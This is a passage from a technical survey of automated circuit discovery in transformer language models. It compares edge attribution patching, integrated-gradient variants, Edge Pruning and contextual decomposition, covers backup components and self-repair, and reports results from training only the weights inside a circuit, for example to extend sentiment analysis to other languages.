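Attribution patching replaces these separate experiments with an estimate. If the loss L changed in a straight line as an activation moved from its clean to its counterfactual value, then the effect of corrupting the edge from u to v would be

effect ≈ (z′ − z)ᵀ ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of v. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, apply this to all edges at once, under the name edge attribution patching (EAP). One run on each prompt supplies the activations and one backward pass supplies the gradients. The algorithm then ranks the edges by absolute score and keeps the top k. On the IOI examples that took ACDC five hours, EAP took 21 seconds.

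EAP's estimates can be poor. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that EAP's scores correlated only weakly with the effects measured by actual patching (R² = 0.27) and overestimated them about twofold. Even so, EAP matched circuits found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. Syed and colleagues suggest using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest.

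A circuit can resemble one found by hand and still not work. When Hanna and colleagues ran EAP's circuits for subject–verb agreement, the circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 edges, partly because EAP had selected many heads but none of their inputs.

### Averaging gradients along a path

Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses the gradient at the clean activation, which describes the loss only near that activation. Suppose the loss depends on an activation a as L = −min(a, 1), so raising a lowers the loss until a reaches 1 and then has no effect. If a is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual one, replacing the clean value with the counterfactual one raises the loss from −1 to 0, so the true effect is 1. But the gradient at a = 2 is zero, so EAP estimates the effect as (0 − 2) × 0 = 0 and discards the edge.

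Hanna and colleagues' variant, EAP-IG, borrows a technique called integrated gradients. It blends the token embeddings of the two prompts in m steps and averages the gradients along the way:

effect ≈ (z′ − z)ᵀ × (1/m) Σ ∇L(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m

They use m = 5. In the example, if a moves in proportion to the blend, it takes the values 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is −1 at the first two and zero at the others, so its average is −0.4 and the estimate is (0 − 2) × (−0.4) = 0.8, close to the real effect.

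Averaging also makes it possible to use KL divergence as the loss. The unaltered model's divergence from itself is zero, the minimum, so the gradient there is zero and EAP would give every edge a score of zero.

On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. When the task was to name a given capital's country, their faithfulness was higher by at least 0.2 at every circuit size. But on IOI, with the logit difference as the metric, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits based on actual patching passed 0.8. To explain EAP-IG's advantage over EAP, Hanna and colleagues compared both methods' estimates with the patching results. EAP-IG was better at picking out the few dozen most important edges, which matter most for a small circuit, but its estimates were not consistently closer to the patching results.

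### Learning which edges to keep

All the methods so far score edges separately, but removing two edges together can have a different effect from the sum of removing each alone. Edge Pruning, by Bhaskar and colleagues, optimises all edges together. It freezes the model's weights and gives each edge a trainable number between 0 and 1, which replaces i in the formula for a node's input. At 0.7, for example, the next node receives 70% of the clean activation and 30% of the counterfactual one. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers to keep the output close to the full model's, while a penalty pushes the share of removed edges towards a target that rises during training. At the end, the algorithm rounds every number to 0 or 1.

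Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three approaches on IOI in GPT-2 small, with about 96.6% of the edges removed. Choosing at random between the two names would give a KL divergence of 0.69.

| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s | – | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |

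The comparison somewhat favours Edge Pruning, which trains directly on the quantity in the table, though the test prompts were new. The gap was much smaller on easier tasks with one sentence template or only two possible answers.

The method needs a lot of memory because it stores every node's output separately instead of keeping a running sum. Bhaskar and colleagues used 32 GPUs to apply it to CodeLlama-13B on logical expressions such as "(not False) and True". They found a circuit of 1,041 edges, under 0.03% of the total, that answered 79.25% correctly, against 82% for the full model. When they added solved examples to the prompt and searched again, they found a circuit of 1,464 edges, 653 of which were also in the first. The circuit found for a task can therefore depend on how the prompt presents the task.

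### Splitting activations

Contextual decomposition for transformers (CD-T) uses no gradients and does not patch edges to score them. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, split a head's activation a into its average μ over a reference set of prompts and the deviation from that average:

γ = μ, β = a − μ

β is the "relevant" part, the one specific to this input. CD-T then carries both parts forward through the network. A linear layer acts on each part separately and divides its constant term between them. Where the model multiplies two quantities, as attention does with queries and keys, only the product of the two relevant parts counts as relevant. If a key is 2 + 1 and a query is 3 + 1 (β first), their product is 12, of which 2 × 3 = 6 is relevant and the other 6 is not. The two parts always add up to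 the true activation, but assigning the mixed terms to γ is a convention.

The search begins with the model's output as its target. It

1. computes how relevant each earlier head is to the target, as the size of β divided by the size of γ on arrival;
2. adds the highest-scoring heads to the circuit;
3. drops any head whose removal improves the circuit's performance;
4. makes the newly selected heads the next targets, and repeats until the circuit performs about as well as the model or stops improving.

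CD-T finds a circuit in seconds, while ACDC takes hours. On three standard tasks, CD-T separated the heads in hand-found circuits from other heads with an average score of 97%, where 50% is chance. It reached full faithfulness with fewer heads than EAP, although hand-found circuits did better than circuits of the same size from either method. Hsu and colleagues tested only circuits of attention heads, not MLPs. Their relevance score ignores direction, so a head that strongly opposes the right answer can rank as high as one that supports it.

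### Natural text without counterfactuals

Most of these methods need pairs of matched prompts. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit analysis, identifies building these pairs as the practical bottleneck that has largely confined circuit discovery to a few standard tasks. Swapping a name in a template is easy, but a customer's review often has no single word whose replacement would change only the sentiment.

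Nur'aini and colleagues adapted CD-T for their Indonesian sentiment circuit by computing the average μ over ordinary examples, with equal numbers for each label, instead of over counterfactuals. If most examples were positive, the average would lean positive, and part of the signal would end up in γ.

They also changed the score so that it takes account of direction. For a head's contribution to the output, it is

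R = β(correct label) − average of β over the other labels

A head scores 2.0 if it adds 2.0 to the correct label and 0.5 and −0.5 to the other two labels. A head that adds −1.0 to the correct label and nothing to the others scores −1.0, so it ranks at the bottom despite its strong effect. For heads that act through later heads, the researchers take the vectors that turn the model's final state into label scores. They subtract the average of the wrong labels' vectors from the correct label's vector and measure how far β points in the resulting direction.

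In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, this method selected 63 of 512 heads on average. With only those heads active and the others set to their averages, the model kept 81% of its accuracy on Indonesian. It kept 43% when the active heads were instead an equal number chosen at random from outside the circuit. Disabling the selected heads cut accuracy by 53%, while disabling the random ones cut it by 14%. The first test was less informative in Buginese, where the model kept 88% of its accuracy even with only the random heads active. Disabling heads still showed a difference there, cutting accuracy by 17% for the selected heads and 2% for the random ones.

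### Choices that change the circuit

Two researchers can run the same algorithm on the same model and find different circuits, because the algorithm leaves several choices to them.

The choice of metric affects which heads a search finds. The hand-found IOI circuit includes "negative" heads, which make the right answer less likely. ACDC missed them when Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference, and found them with the KL divergence only at very small thresholds. Someone who trained only the components in a circuit that lacked these heads would leave them frozen.

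The results of circuit discovery also depend on what replaces a removed activation: zeros, an average, or the value from another prompt. Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on two tiny transformers built to run known programs. It recovered both circuits perfectly with zeros but did badly with values from other inputs. In ordinary language models, zeros may lie outside the range that later layers normally receive, so the model can break even when the removed component was unimportant. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, retested the hand-found IOI circuit and obtained lower faithfulness when they used values from other prompts instead of averages. Some combinations of settings gave scores above 100% or below 0%. According to *CircuitKIT*, changing the type of ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

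The threshold, or the number of edges to keep, sets the size of the circuit, and no value is obviously right. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits with 1–2% of the edges and at least 85% of the model's performance. Kasliwal and colleagues used EAP-IG on matched harmful and harmless prompts to find a circuit for refusal. They kept a fixed fraction of the units in every layer, which spreads the circuit over the whole network even if some layers matter little.

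Granularity matters most for editing. Circuits of edges can be much sparser than circuits of whole heads, but an edge has no weights of its own, because it only represents one block's output forming part of another's input. Researchers therefore have to translate the circuit into weights before training. A circuit with very few edges can still involve many components, which leaves many weights free to change. Chen and colleagues simplify this translation by using single weight matrices as the nodes. Kasliwal and colleagues score units at the output matrix of each MLP, so that each selected unit corresponds to a known slice of the weights.

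### Results on a common benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark that fixes most of these choices. It covers IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions, with prescribed counterfactuals, in four models of up to 8 billion parameters. To avoid depending on one threshold, it measures faithfulness f at circuit sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the edges and combines the results in two scores:

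CPR = ∫ f(k) dk, CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

where k is the share of edges kept. CPR rewards circuits that perform the task well, and higher is better. CMD measures the distance from the full model's behaviour, so 0 is best. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report a competition on the same benchmark. The table shows CMD for selected methods.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Easy science questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
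|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Actual patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Integrated gradients, whole nodes | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – |
| Average of four methods (2025) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | – |
| Filtered EAP-IG (2025) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | – |

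Mueller and colleagues found that EAP-IG was the best of their original methods on average. Actual patching did badly outside GPT-2 small, which is surprising because EAP only approximates it. They ran patching on fewer examples because it is slow, and it tests each edge in isolation. Whole-node circuits did poorly, partly because the benchmark counts all of a node's outgoing edges. This is a disadvantage for explaining a model using only a few connections, but it matters less to someone who intends to train whole heads.

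The competition brought modest gains. One team got the best CPR by averaging the scores from three versions of EAP and a form of Edge Pruning that started from EAP-IG's scores. Another repeatedly resampled the training examples and discarded edges whose estimated effect kept changing sign. It did best on CMD overall, but on multiple choice in Llama it scored 0.45, far worse than plain EAP's 0.09. A newer method, *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026), scores about as well as EAP and EAP-IG.

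### When faithfulness favours the worse circuit

These comparisons assume that a more faithful circuit is a better one. Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) on pairs of circuits of equal size. They called a circuit better if it gave the same answer as the full model more often on unseen prompts, while edges outside the circuit took their values from other prompts. They then checked which circuit in each pair had the better KL score on a separate set of prompts.

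For circuits found by ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and a learned-mask method, the KL score ranked the worse circuit, the one that agreed with the model's answers less often, higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. Some mismatch between the score and answer agreement is expected, because a tiny shift in probabilities can flip a close answer while a larger shift elsewhere leaves the answer unchanged. Geng and colleagues measured the size of these errors on variants of known circuits, made by swapping components in and out. When activations from other prompts replaced those of the excluded components, the wrongly ranked circuit agreed with the model only 1 to 4 percentage points less often, on average, across four language-model tasks. When zeros replaced them, the ranking was wrong in 53.4% of pairs on the task of completing a range of years, and the wrongly ranked circuit agreed with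 the model 25.5 points less often on average.

Geng and colleagues attribute the errors partly to "context distortion". Replacing the signals outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it, so a circuit can score well because it works with the replacements. When they restored selected signals from the intact model, 96 of 100 persistent errors reversed. They had picked those 100 cases for the test, so the figure does not show how much of the overall error rate comes from context distortion. Their own standard for the better circuit also relies on replaced signals and compares only final answers, so it cannot establish which of two circuits is closer to the model's normal computation.

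## Redundant and compensating components that circuit discovery misses

A circuit can reproduce a behaviour almost perfectly and still leave out components that would produce it just as well. Faithfulness tests don't detect the omission because they only check whether the circuit is sufficient on its own. A complete circuit contains every component that contributes to the behaviour, including backups. If the circuit is incomplete, training only its components freezes backups that were in the model before training began, and these may go on producing the old answer.

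### Why testing one component at a time misses backups

Suppose a later component computes max(a, b) from the outputs a and b of two earlier components, and both outputs are 1 on the normal prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Activation patching can test the earlier components by noising, which corrupts one activation in the normal run, or by denoising, which restores one activation in the corrupted run. If either output is corrupted in the normal run, the other keeps the maximum at 1, so noising misses both components. The corrupted run gives max(0, 0) = 0, and restoring either output raises this to 1, so denoising finds both.

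If the later component computes min(a, b) instead, the results are reversed. Corrupting either input lowers the output from 1 to 0, so noising finds both. Restoring only one gives min(1, 0) = 0, so denoising finds neither.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) call these two cases an OR gate and an AND gate. They add a third, the ADDER, which sums its inputs.

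| | OR: max(a, b) | AND: min(a, b) | ADDER: a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs normal | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| One normal, one corrupted | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Found by noising | neither | both | both |
| Found by denoising | both | neither | both |

With two inputs, both tests produce the state in the middle row. Noising compares that state with the row above, and denoising compares it with the row below.

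Most circuit discovery algorithms use noising, and they handle an OR gate in different ways. ACDC removes whichever input it tests first, because the output doesn't change, and then has to keep the other. Edge Pruning also tends to keep only one input, because a second makes the circuit larger without making it more faithful. Which one it keeps depends on the starting values of its mask. EAP scores each edge while all the others are intact, so it gives both inputs a score near zero and can drop both.

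Missed backups are mainly a problem for edits that remove a behaviour. If the circuit contains a but not b, training that drives a to 0 still leaves the output at max(0, 1) = 1, so the old behaviour remains. The trainable weights might learn to override b downstream, but b would still be in the model. Switching on a behaviour that is currently off is easier, because raising a alone is enough.

### Combining noising and denoising

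A more direct test of completeness is to remove the circuit from the model and see whether the behaviour persists. The original definition, from the paper on the IOI circuit, was stricter and required the circuit C and the full model G to behave alike after removing any part K of the circuit from both, so that D(C∖K ‖ G∖K) stays small for every K. There are far too many subsets to check, so Chen and colleagues measure D(G∖C ‖ G), the change in the model's output when the whole circuit is removed. A larger change indicates a more complete circuit.

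This knockout test can also miss components. Removing one input of an AND gate disables the gate, so a circuit can pass without containing the other input. According to Chen and colleagues, the smallest circuit with the best faithfulness has every AND and ADDER input but only one input per OR gate. The smallest circuit with the best completeness has every OR and ADDER input but only one input per AND gate. An editor can assume that a circuit contains every input to all three kinds of gate only if it passes both tests.

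Their remedy is to run existing algorithms in both directions:

- ACDC adds the effects of an edge under noising and denoising, and removes the edge only if the sum is below the threshold.
- EAP adds the gradient estimate at the normal prompt to the one at the corrupted prompt.
- Edge Pruning learns a separate mask for each direction and averages the two.

Comparing the noising circuit with the denoising circuit also sorts the edges by type. Edges found only by noising belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to ADDERs. The two circuits must be about the same size, because a much larger one will contain ADDER edges that the other left out, and the comparison will misclassify them.

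Chen and colleagues tested combined circuits on GPT-2 small, using three tasks and circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Knocking out a combined circuit hurt performance more than knocking out a noising circuit of the same size, and the gap was largest for EAP. Faithfulness stayed about the same for ACDC and Edge Pruning and improved for EAP.

The combined circuits were also more repeatable. The researchers ran each search with 30 random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits disagreed. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, combining the two directions reduced the average disagreement by about 90 edges for Edge Pruning, 22 for ACDC and 5 for EAP. EAP improved least because it misses OR edges consistently instead of picking one at random.

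The gates also matched earlier findings about the IOI circuit. OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, as expected of backups, while AND gates joined heads with different functions. For example, one head that detects repeated patterns needed input both from heads that spot duplicate tokens and from heads that look at the previous token.

Chen and colleagues concede that their contribution is mostly theoretical, since the combined circuits are generally no more faithful than the old ones. They did not use the circuits for model editing, where finding the backups should matter most. Real components contribute to varying degrees, so sorting them into three types of gate is an idealisation.

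### Self-repair after an ablation

In the OR example, b is active all along. Other components change what they do when an earlier one fails, which researchers call self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, noticed this when two measures of importance gave conflicting results. A layer's direct effect is what its output adds to the answer's logit through the residual stream, excluding its effect on later layers. Ablating the layer should lower the logit by at least that much, since the ablation can also disrupt later layers that depend on it.

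"The Hydra Effect" tested whether later components compensate when an attention layer is ablated, using a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual prompts. The experiment replaced each layer's attention output, one layer at a time, with its values from 15 other prompts. In most layers, this lowered the answer's logit by less than the layer's direct effect on it. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later components restored about 70% of the lost logit.

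Part of the compensation came from other attention layers. On one prompt, ablating the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute more. The rest came from late MLPs that normally suppress the model's top answer, but suppressed it less when it had less support. At layer 23 of 32, almost all of the compensation came from these MLPs.

The researchers who found the IOI circuit had already seen backup heads in GPT-2 small. They suspected the cause was dropout, a training technique that encourages redundancy by randomly switching off parts of a network. But the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot explain every case. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would have a similar effect, but they didn't test this.

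Removing a whole attention layer is a drastic intervention. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads instead, and used ordinary text rather than factual prompts. They define

self-repair = change in the answer's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. In tests on a million tokens of text, self-repair occurred when many of the later-layer heads in Pythia-1B were removed, and it also occurred in other model families. It was usually partial and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, and the model did better without the head.

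Rushing and Nanda identify several causes, which have different consequences for an edit.

Normalisation can partly compensate for the removal of a head. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so the division amplifies everything else. By a rough estimate, this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect.

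Removing a head can reduce erasure, in which later neurons cancel part of the head's output. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the answer's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the net loss is only 0.3. A few neurons can account for much of the erasure. In one test on Llama-7B, the most important of the last MLP's 11,008 neurons offset at least 10% of a head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons responsible vary from prompt to prompt.

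The IOI circuit has main heads that copy the right name to the output and backup heads that seem to do so only when the main heads fail. Rushing and Nanda found that the backup heads also copy names in ordinary text. On IOI prompts, they began copying when they were given the residual stream that the main heads normally read. One possible explanation is that the stream carries a signal that a name still needs copying, and the first head able to copy it does so and removes the signal.

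Only the backup heads are a second source of the old behaviour, so an edit meant to remove it has to change them too. The other two causes make a component look less important than it is, so a search may miss it, but they don't mean the behaviour is stored elsewhere.

Rushing and Nanda think that circuit discovery can tolerate a good deal of self-repair because it only requires identifying which components matter. A few components matter so much more than the rest that partial repair rarely changes the result, though borderline components are more likely to be misclassified. To reduce false repair, they suggest holding the normalisation factor fixed during ablation and not replacing activations with zeros, which changes the norm of the residual stream most.

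Layers also counteract each other without any ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, a layer tended to partly reverse the previous layer's contribution. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where −1 means opposite directions and 0 means no relation. Changing the strength of one layer's contribution also changed the next layer's correction. An edit that adds a vector in one layer could therefore lose part of its effect in the next. GPT-2 is one of the two families without this pattern, so the many circuit studies that use it may understate the problem.

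### One behaviour, many circuits

Even a circuit that passes every test may look different the next time someone runs the search. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, resampled the same examples 100 times and searched for a circuit each time, using EAP and its variants on GPT-2 small and two versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index:

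J = edges in both circuits / edges in at least one

Two circuits of 100 edges that share 50 of them score 50/150, or about 0.33. Méloux and colleagues also varied the wording of the prompts, the type of patching and the method for averaging scores over examples. Almost all of these changes produced very different circuits.

Some of the instability in which edges a circuit contains comes from the model. When every edge of GPT-2 small was patched exactly, without gradient estimates, an edge's effect still varied widely from one indirect object identification (IOI) prompt to the next. Gradient methods add their own errors, and applying a cut-off to the scores means that small differences can change which edges are included.

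The circuits are not arbitrary, though. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied several defensible choices, including the metric, the ablation and the size threshold. The resulting circuits scored 0.27 on its measure of instability, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size.

Different circuits might carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simple copying task in five Pythia models. The model sees five words followed by a target word, then some distractors, then the same five words again, and has to predict the target. They ran ACDC separately on common and rare words, with three repeats each, and obtained 75 circuits.

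The circuits for common and rare words had different edges, but each worked about equally well on the other's words. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches on words of the same frequency also found different circuits that did the same job. As a check, the researchers trained small models on a task that required two mechanisms, and their tests detected the difference.

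Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the algorithm picks one of many equivalent circuits, and that small differences in the data determine which one. They cite an exhaustive search of small networks trained on logical functions, which found several circuits that reproduced the same network without error. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' own knockout test, removing a circuit's edges cut accuracy to zero. This doesn't show that the circuit is unique, because removing the core it shares with the others is enough to break the task.

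By contrast, the circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* agreed in function barely more often than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.01, where 1 is perfect agreement). The two findings may be compatible, because Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only the words, while *Explanation Multiplicity* also changed the method. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that different sentence templates for the same task also activate distinct circuits, and recommends searching for each circuit separately.

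If a circuit changes with the examples used to find it, the choice of examples partly determines which weights an edit changes. The effect may be smaller than the Jaccard scores suggest, because circuits with different edges can contain the same heads and MLPs, and editing methods usually train whole components. But if two circuits are interchangeable, training only one leaves the other frozen and able to produce the old behaviour.

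*Demystifying Variance* reports that the scoring method CEAP gives more consistent circuits than EAP-IG when the data are resampled, at similar faithfulness. To get a more stable circuit, Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. This finds the edges that the runs share, but it can discard the backups that an editor needs. If three edges are interchangeable and each run keeps one of them at random, none is likely to appear in most runs. Someone who wants to remove a behaviour may do better to train everything that appears in any run, although this makes the edit less restricted.

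### Components that serve several tasks

A complete and stable circuit can still overlap with the circuits of other tasks. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the circuits for IOI and for a task about coloured objects share about 78% of their attention heads in GPT-2 Medium. Training the IOI heads would therefore change most of the heads that the other task uses, even if everything outside the IOI circuit were frozen.

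One precaution is to find the circuits for both the target task and the retained tasks, then train only the components that don't overlap. Chen and colleagues warn in *Navigating by Old Maps* that intersecting two circuits gives a biased picture of where the tasks conflict, because of OR gates. If the target task can use either component a or component b, and a retained task needs a, the intersection marks a as a conflict even though the target task could rely on b alone. They therefore translate each circuit into a logical formula and use a solver to find the smallest set of requirements that cannot all hold together.

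This way of avoiding the conflict works when the target task has to keep running or improve. To remove the target behaviour, the edit has to deal with both a and b, and the conflict over a remains.

### Directions that work only when patched

The opposite error is also possible, in which patching identifies a location that the model doesn't use. It arises when researchers patch a single direction within an activation instead of the whole activation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output:

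h = (x, 0, x), y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

Only h₃ carries the signal to the output. The output ignores h₁, and h₂ could affect the output but is always 0. Suppose we patch along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The patch replaces the sum h₁ + h₂, which is 1, with its value from the other run, 5, and leaves h₁ − h₂ and h₃ unchanged. The activation goes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. The patch produces this output by using the information in h₁, which has no effect on the output, to switch on h₂, which is normally inactive. The result could be mistaken for evidence that the patch found where the network stores x.

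In GPT-2 small, an MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 neurons to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations have no effect on the MLP's output. Makelov and colleagues used gradient descent to search for a direction in the layer-8 MLP that encodes the order of the names in IOI prompts, although earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. They measured the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of more than 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

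| What they patched | Layer-8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by gradient descent | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part of the MLP direction is the part that the output matrix maps to zero, and for the residual-stream direction it is the part that does not affect the name-copying heads. The MLP direction loses most of its effect without this part, and patching the whole MLP has no useful effect. The residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the whole residual stream does have a useful effect.

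The same mechanism may explain why ROME can edit a fact in a layer that doesn't store it. ROME's update and an intervention along a single direction in the activations both add a fixed vector to the MLP's output, scaled by how strongly the activation points in some direction. Makelov and colleagues looked for an intervention of this kind to match each of a set of ROME edits in GPT-2 XL. In layers 20 to 35, the interventions were very similar to the edits. When they removed the part of the direction that the output matrix maps to zero, the rewrite score fell below 0.001.

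A rank-one edit can take information about the subject that the MLP contains but doesn't use and connect it to the output. This is legitimate because an edit is meant to change the model, but the original association may remain intact elsewhere.

"Illusion" may be the wrong word, because the MLP might contain two meaningful directions whose effects normally cancel, and a patch along one would then reveal something real. Makelov and colleagues consider this possible but unlikely, partly because they found an effective direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They recommend searching in the residual stream, which later layers cannot bypass, and checking any direction by more than its effect on the output.

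## Training only the components in a circuit

A fact edit such as ROME changes a single matrix, but a circuit for judging sentiment or refusing requests can include dozens of attention heads or thousands of smaller units across many layers. Training such a circuit takes ordinary gradient descent, with a mask that restricts updates to the circuit. Earlier work gave some reason to expect this to succeed. Frankle and Carbin (2019) found in their "lottery ticket" experiments that large networks contain small subnetworks that train well on their own. In their work on skill localization, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) traced most of what a model gains from fine-tuning to a small share of its weights. Li and colleagues' circuit-tuning (2025) then made circuit discovery part of training. As Nur'aini and colleagues describe it, the method repeatedly prunes a circuit found with edge attribution patching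 and updates only the parameters in it. Three newer methods find the circuit once, before training, and keep the mask fixed.

### From a circuit to a set of weights

To turn a circuit into a mask, researchers have to decide which weights belong to each component. An attention head has four matrices. Its query and key matrices determine which tokens it takes information from, and its value and output matrices determine what it passes on. Nur'aini and colleagues used circuit-targeted supervised fine-tuning (CT-SFT) to extend Indonesian sentiment analysis to other languages. CT-SFT trains all four matrices of every selected head and freezes the other heads, the MLPs and the embeddings.

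In Llama-3.2-1B, each head has 2,048 × 64 = 131,072 weights in each of these matrices. The circuit has 62.75 heads on average, which should give about 33 million weights. Nur'aini and colleagues count 29.10 million, or 2.355% of the model, including the normalisation weights. Their count is probably lower because groups of four heads in this model share their key and value matrices. As a result, the mask also can't fully separate selected heads from frozen ones, since training one head's keys changes up to three of its neighbours. The normalisation weights, which CT-SFT also trains, affect even more of the model because they rescale the input to every block.

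C-ΔΘ, Kasliwal and colleagues' method for refusals, works on MLPs instead. Its units are the individual numbers that an MLP adds to the residual stream, 4,096 per layer in Llama-3.1-8B. Each unit has its own 14,336 weights in the MLP's output matrix. A mask of the top 20% of units contains 25,395 units, or about 364 million weights, 4.5% of the model.

*Constructive Circuit Amplification* (Prakash, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses a finer mask for mathematical reasoning. The mask has a separate entry for each head's query, key and value matrix and for each MLP neuron, so a head's query matrix can change while its key matrix stays frozen.

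### Extending a sentiment circuit to other languages

Nur'aini and colleagues built their circuit in three rounds, working backwards from the output and taking the top 10% of heads each time. They then pruned it, removing a head if this improved

0.7 × faithfulness + 0.3 × knockout

and lowered faithfulness by at most two points. Knockout is the percentage of the model's accuracy that disappears when the selected heads are disabled: 52.82% for the final circuit and 14.08% for random heads from outside it.

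They then trained the model on 25, 50, 75 or 100 examples in Acehnese, Buginese, Javanese or Minangkabau, with four random seeds. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over languages, training sizes and seeds. The emotion and topic classification tasks check for damage to other skills. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a common alternative to full fine-tuning that saves memory and compute by freezing the original weights and training small matrices added to them.

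| What the training changed | Target languages | Indonesian | Emotion | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 49.8 | 73.5 | 41.3 | 51.3 |
| Circuit heads | 54.4 | 69.5 | 40.2 | 69.3 |
| Random heads outside the circuit | 53.6 | 70.3 | 36.1 | 64.3 |
| Heads with the lowest scores | 53.2 | 69.7 | 32.9 | 69.2 |
| Heads with scores nearest zero | 50.5 | 65.5 | 39.4 | 58.7 |
| LoRA matrices | 50.3 | 73.0 | 41.1 | 48.5 |
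| All weights | 55.3 | 62.4 | 6.1 | 12.2 |

Training the circuit raised accuracy in the target languages by 4.6 points on average, although accuracy in Acehnese fell from 52.3% to 50.0%. Training random heads outside the circuit raised average accuracy by only 0.8 points less, even though the circuit's knockout score was nearly four times theirs. Full fine-tuning did slightly better than training the circuit.

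Training only the circuit heads or only random heads also reduced Indonesian performance less than full fine-tuning did, with slightly smaller losses for the random heads. LoRA reduced it least, but raised scores in the target languages by only 0.5 points, so it may have changed the model very little.

Training the circuit had its clearest advantage over training random heads on emotion and topic classification. The topic scores are hard to interpret as retention, because the circuit-trained model ended 18 points above where it started. Perhaps the training taught it to answer with one of the listed labels. The fully fine-tuned model scored 6.1% on emotion, far below the 20% that guessing among the five labels would give, which suggests that it often stopped giving valid labels.

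In the larger Llama-3.2-3B, circuit heads and random heads both reached 58.7% in the target languages. The random heads scored higher on topics (70.3% against 68.5%), and the circuit heads scored higher on emotion (36.8% against 33.5%). Emotion is therefore the only one of the four measures on which the circuit heads clearly led in both models.

Nur'aini and colleagues also tested whether the normalisation weights accounted for the improvement. Training those weights alone brought the 1B model's accuracy in the target languages to only 50.7%, while training the circuit heads alone brought it to 54.2% and kept Indonesian accuracy at 71.9%. Training both raised target-language accuracy by another 0.2 points but lowered Indonesian accuracy by 2.4 points, so the more strictly localised method, training only the heads, had the better trade-off.

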